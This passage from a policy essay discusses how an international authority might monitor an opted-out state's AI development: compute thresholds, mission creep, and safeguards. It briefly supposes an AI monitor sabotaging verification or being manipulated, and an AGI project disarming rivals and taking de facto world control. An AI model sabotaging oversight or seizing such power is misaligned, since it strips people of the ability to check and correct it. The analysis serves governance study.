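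Suppose members are 89% sure that the smelter is training a frontier model, and that such a model would have a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe. Even a perfectly successful strike would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by only about 0.9 percentage points. The strike would make the world more dangerous if its chance of starting an equally terrible war were higher than that, which it easily could be against a nuclear power. A strike on a small country without powerful allies might be less likely to start a wider war, but it would still kill people to prevent something that probably would not have happened.

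Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% would see a far stronger case for the strike. This disagreement is about what the model would do, so better evidence about the building cannot settle it.

Preventive war is plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have historically resorted to it when they feared that a rival could gain a decisive advantage. The paper gives reasons to doubt that this would happen with AI, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. But it argues that these powers might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Leaders could also miscalculate if they had to interpret huge streams of AI-generated data under time pressure, and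 false alarms would be especially dangerous in such a crisis.

Doing nothing also risks war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects and an unrestrained race both increase the risk of nuclear escalation, but it does not settle which risk is greater. Given this uncertainty, an authority for opted-out states should not have the power to authorize force. It could still publish its finding about the smelter, warn hospitals and power companies to strengthen their defences, and suspend the chip sales. If members thought this was not enough, they would have to make their case to the Security Council, where a veto might stop them.

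A state under suspicion can also make an attack less likely by showing that it does not threaten others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that defines how a model should behave, so that the model would refuse to help violate it. The paper concedes that training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour. Ruritania's neighbours would also need a way to check that the model in the smelter was the one Ruritania had described.

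## Whether the monitoring would stay within its limits

Ruritania, for its part, worries that the treaty under which it agreed to report on a few very large data centres might in ten years cover laptops, laboratories and police files. This could happen because dangerous AI needs less and less hardware, because officials stretch the powers they already have, or because whoever runs the monitoring ends up with the strongest AI.

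### Less hardware every year

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement would monitor every cluster above 16 H100s, cite a historical threefold fall each year. They accept that the size limit for unmonitored clusters would have to fall at the same rate to give the same assurance. If the computing required falls by a factor of r each year, a limit of 16 chips reaches a single chip after:

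t = ln 16 ÷ ln r years

With r = 3, that takes about two and a half years. Another year or two at the same rate would bring in powerful gaming computers.

Most newer estimates are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of two- to sixfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and estimated a sixfold yearly fall, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and estimates a sixtyfold yearly fall.

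The table applies these rates to the draft's limit and to a 1,000-chip limit. Under the minimum package, Ruritania would have to declare any data centre with more than 1,000 chips.

| Yearly fall | Who estimates it | From 16 chips to one | From 1,000 chips to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Low end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 4 years | 10 years |
| Threefold | Scher and colleagues | 2.5 years | 6.3 years |
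| Sixfold | Ho and colleagues | 1.5 years | 3.9 years |
| Tenfold | Epoch AI | 1.2 years | 3 years |
| Sixtyfold | MIRI | 8 months | 20 months |

These rates may not hold on small clusters, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extrapolates from small experiments and suggests that two changes, both of which help more in larger training runs, could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Epoch AI reports that a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design in a tiny training run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. Somebody with 16 chips would therefore gain less from such ideas than a large company would. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which capabilities eventually stagnate if training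 compute stops growing, but adds that developers stuck with fixed compute might find algorithms that suit small runs.

People with small clusters can also fine-tune a model that somebody else has trained. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. The pressure to monitor small clusters would therefore remain even if training from scratch stayed expensive.

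Scher and colleagues want to stop the fall itself by banning research that makes general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think that without a ban, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, agrees that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He expects compute-based governance to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

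A research ban would move the monitoring from chips to people. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The paper lists interviews with researchers, monitoring software on their work computers, lie detectors and sting operations as possible methods, and estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research. For a Ruritanian mathematician, this would be far more intrusive than a meter on a power line. It would also reach the universities that the minimum package mostly leaves alone.

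Since the authority would only monitor an opted-out state, it could do without a research ban there and tolerate some gaps. The treaty could set a permanent floor for reporting, for example by never requiring reports on general AI models from anyone with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents. If the computing power needed for a given model fell tenfold each year, one that needs 1,000 chips today would need only one chip in three years, so dangerous models would eventually go unreported. Governments would then have to rely on defences such as DNA screening and faster software repairs. This is a serious drawback, but searching every home and office would be worse and would probably still miss people. The floor could not protect makers of biological design tools, who would have to report dangerous tools of any size, so the treaty would need to define those tools especially narrowly.

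### How mandates grow

If a treaty limits an authority to dangers that cross borders, somebody must still decide which dangers do. The US Supreme Court faced a similar question in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). The constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states, and Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had exceeded his federal wheat quota with grain meant largely for his own farm. The Court held that Congress could regulate even this wheat, because farmers who grow their own buy less of it and together affect the national market. An ambitious official could similarly argue that, although one chatbot in a Ruritanian classroom affects nobody abroad, millions of them might affect world demand for chips. The capability test is less open to this argument than an effects test, because it is based on the harm that a single system could do.

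Officials can also expand monitoring by interpreting a single word broadly. An American surveillance law let investigators demand business records that were relevant to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 a secret court accepted the government's view that this covered the phone records of nearly everyone in the country. The public learned of the programme in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about it, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorized it. Limiting the authority to information "relevant to catastrophic risk" would leave at least as much room for interpretation.

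Some reinterpretation is sensible. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed in 1992 that existing agreements, whose text had not changed, let the agency look for undeclared material as well as check what states had declared. An AI authority will probably have a similar failure, and its members may then want it to do more.

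Data collected for one purpose attract new users in much the same way. The European Union built Eurodac, a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, to work out which country should handle each application. It began operating in 2003, and since 2015 police have been able to search it for suspects in serious crimes. A register of Ruritania's data centres would interest tax inspectors, commercial rivals and militaries planning air strikes.

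The dispute over spying in Iraq shows that a monitoring body can also lose control of its equipment. UN inspectors had their own reason to listen to Iraqi communications, because Iraq was hiding material from them. But the Washington Post reported in March 1999 that American intelligence had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from the inspectors' cameras, and had used them to intercept Iraqi military communications without the UN body's knowledge. American officials said their support was meant to help the inspections. That year the UN replaced the inspection commission with one that employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. The new commission's head, Hans Blix, wanted governments to give the inspectors intelligence but get none back.

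Ruritania could ask for similar rules, along with the right to take apart a randomly chosen copy of each meter before the authority installs the rest. That would make it risky to hide antennas in the meters. It would not stop an inspector from telling a government what he had seen.

### The first project to build AGI

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe a more drastic possibility in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which they present as work in progress. They argue that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. The project would choose the principles its AI followed, and its governing board would probably make the final decision. If the AI then improved very quickly, the project might gain a large enough lead to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop rivals from building anything similar. Nobody could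 then force the project to share power, although it could choose to.

An authority that only reads reports and power meters would be far from this position. A body that also built frontier models might reach it, especially if it could forbid everyone else to build them, as MacAskill's proposed coalition would. This is a strong reason to keep the monitoring body separate from any joint AI project, even though the project's engineers would make good inspectors.

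The argument depends heavily on how fast AI can improve itself. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated AI progress with no additional chips or human researchers, and it kept accelerating in 49% of the runs. The rate of efficiency gains was the largest source of uncertainty, since published estimates differ by an order of magnitude. The model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so 49% may be too high. Phil Trammell also argues, in a July 2026 report summarized in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even with millions of AI researchers, the difficulty of dividing up their work and recombining the results could limit progress.

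MacAskill and Hadshar would prefer several democracies to run the project, so that if one became authoritarian the others could resist. But they point out that a coalition is harder for outsiders to restrain than a single country, because it would have more military power and could include the entire chip supply chain. Ruritania would therefore be safer from a dictator if the project had many members, but less able to resist anything those members agreed on.

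The Forethought note also calls for major benefits for outsiders and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. Without these, frightened governments might steal the model, cut corners on safety in their own projects or attack. Such reassurances would be hard to make credible once the project could overpower everyone. Before then, Ruritania could ask for its own engineers to help test the project's models, and countries that make essential parts for chip factories could threaten to withhold them. Outsiders would lose both kinds of leverage if the project no longer needed anyone's cooperation, so they would have to get their guarantees early.

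### When the monitor is an AI

The monitor could also be an AI. Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, imagined an "AI Nanny" slightly more intelligent than people and with surveillance powers. It would hold back far more powerful AI, either permanently or until people understood how to build it well. Goertzel thought people might come to want this as protection against nanotechnology, synthetic biology and AI.

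According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that making such a system safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. If that is right, the AI nanny is not much use as a stopgap, because anyone who could build it safely could nearly build the superintelligence it was supposed to delay.

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin tries to avoid this problem with AI that is good at only a few tasks, such as finding patterns in surveillance data. The intelligence service of a nuclear superpower would use it to gain a decisive lead over other states, and then set up an "AI Police" to find forbidden AI research anywhere in the world. Turchin does not recommend the plan. He warns that a government that overestimated its lead could start a world war, and that a successful takeover could produce a global totalitarian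 state or one that corrupt officials ran for profit. Narrow AI may well be easier to control than Goertzel's nanny, but Turchin's plan includes no way to control the government that owns it.

The authority needs nothing like this, because it could leave decisions to people, as the World Health Organization does when it scans for outbreaks. Yet even an AI that only advises can do harm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* discusses using AI to search developers' code for banned work, and warns that the AI would have to resist manipulation and must not try to sabotage the verification. Analysts who never look at what the AI discards would not notice if it had been manipulated or was sabotaging the work. The authority could have models from rival countries examine the same data, and have people check a random sample of the cases that every model dismissed.

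### Bostrom's case for stronger control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the world may need far more control than this. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Every ball drawn so far has been beneficial or a mixed blessing, but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have banned the materials, and a few people among billions would have wanted to use the bomb.

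Bostrom thinks that if humanity discovers a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, the world will need much better policing to stop individuals from using it and much better global governance to stop states. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, while AI scans the recordings and alerts officials to anything suspicious. Bostrom does not advocate building this, and he acknowledges that such powers could help a tyranny. He claims that people might have to choose between such surveillance and devastation.

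If falling compute requirements let anyone train a model that could kill millions, AI would be a black ball. Ruritania's opt-out would then look reckless, because its sole control over its own policing would endanger everyone else.

Bostrom's critics fear a world government more than the risks it would be meant to prevent. The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government could become a permanent tyranny. Contact with freer and richer neighbours helped to weaken earlier totalitarian states, but a world government would have none. The economist Robin Hanson has warned that a single government could make a fatal decision for the whole world, whereas separate states make different mistakes.

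The same objection applies to the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. They admit that a government could misuse the provisions for centralizing AI hardware and tracking researchers. But they expect a greater danger without an agreement, because between one and ten people might then control superintelligence.

Nobody can measure how likely a black ball is, or how likely the controls against it are to become tyrannical, so this dispute will not end soon. But a government can support limited monitoring whichever side it takes. Reports on frontier models could give early warning of a black ball without requiring anyone to wear a camera. Bostrom could still object that the warning might come too late to build the controls he has in mind.

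### Safeguards

A closed list of what Ruritania must report protects well against reinterpretation, but officials can still extend a listed item by changing a number. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the training thresholds, shrink the permitted cluster size or widen the research restrictions if waiting posed a security risk. The changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved them. An AI authority probably needs some such emergency power, because algorithms can improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate. But no emergency change should go below the permanent floor, and the head of the body should not be able to reissue one that has lapsed.

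Expiry dates force governments to defend a power again. The American law behind the phone records programme had one, and Congress renewed it several times while the public knew nothing about the programme. When the law came up for renewal in 2015, after Snowden's leaks, Congress ended the bulk collection. An expiry date is therefore most useful when people know what they are renewing. Expiry dates can also end valuable monitoring, as when Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel. The AI treaty could make the original monitoring permanent and let only later additions expire.

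A joint project to build AGI is different, because nobody yet knows how to govern one. Forethought suggests an interim arrangement that members would have to renegotiate after a set number of years, as members of the satellite organization Intelsat did. This would work only if the project still could not ignore its members when the time came to renegotiate.

Governments can drop rules on data use in an emergency. In 1942 Congress removed confidentiality protections from American census records. Margo Anderson and William Seltzer later found that in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Data the authority never collects can't be misused, which is another reason to prefer slow power meters to fast probes.

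However, a complete ban on new uses would go too far. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, the states behind the nuclear test monitoring network agreed to share its recordings with tsunami warning centres. The AI treaty could allow a new use if the members approved it openly and the state that supplied the data consented.

A court could enforce all of these limits if Ruritania could bring a case and see at least a summary of the evidence. The secret court that approved the phone records programme heard only the government's side. Outside courts have sometimes made international bodies fairer. The UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a terrorism sanctions list in 2001 without a hearing. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the European measure that froze his assets, and the Security Council later appointed an independent ombudsperson to review such listings.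 For searches, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. Without a deadline for accepting a judge, Ruritania could block every search by rejecting every candidate.

Courts depend on their rulings being obeyed, so they are a weak defence against a body with overwhelming AI. Dividing power in advance may work better. Every member, including those that have opted out, could send analysts to work on the authority's satellite images. This would also help with Turchin's worry that a centralized system may have a blind spot at its centre. Sensitive reports could go to a smaller group drawn from rival states.

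States could also share the power to stop AI projects, for example through remote off-switches on chips that 30% of the members could trigger together. A low threshold makes it hard for a few governments to protect a dangerous project, but it also lets a minority, such as 12 of 40 members, shut down a competitor's industry. Off-switches would give the authority's members the control that Ruritania opted out of, so chips in an opted-out state should not have them.

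Sharing the monitoring also has a practical limit, because the United States and China have most of the computing power needed to analyse the data. Ruritania's analysts might not be able to check every conclusion about a foreign data centre, but they could still see whether the authority had begun to ask for things not on the list.
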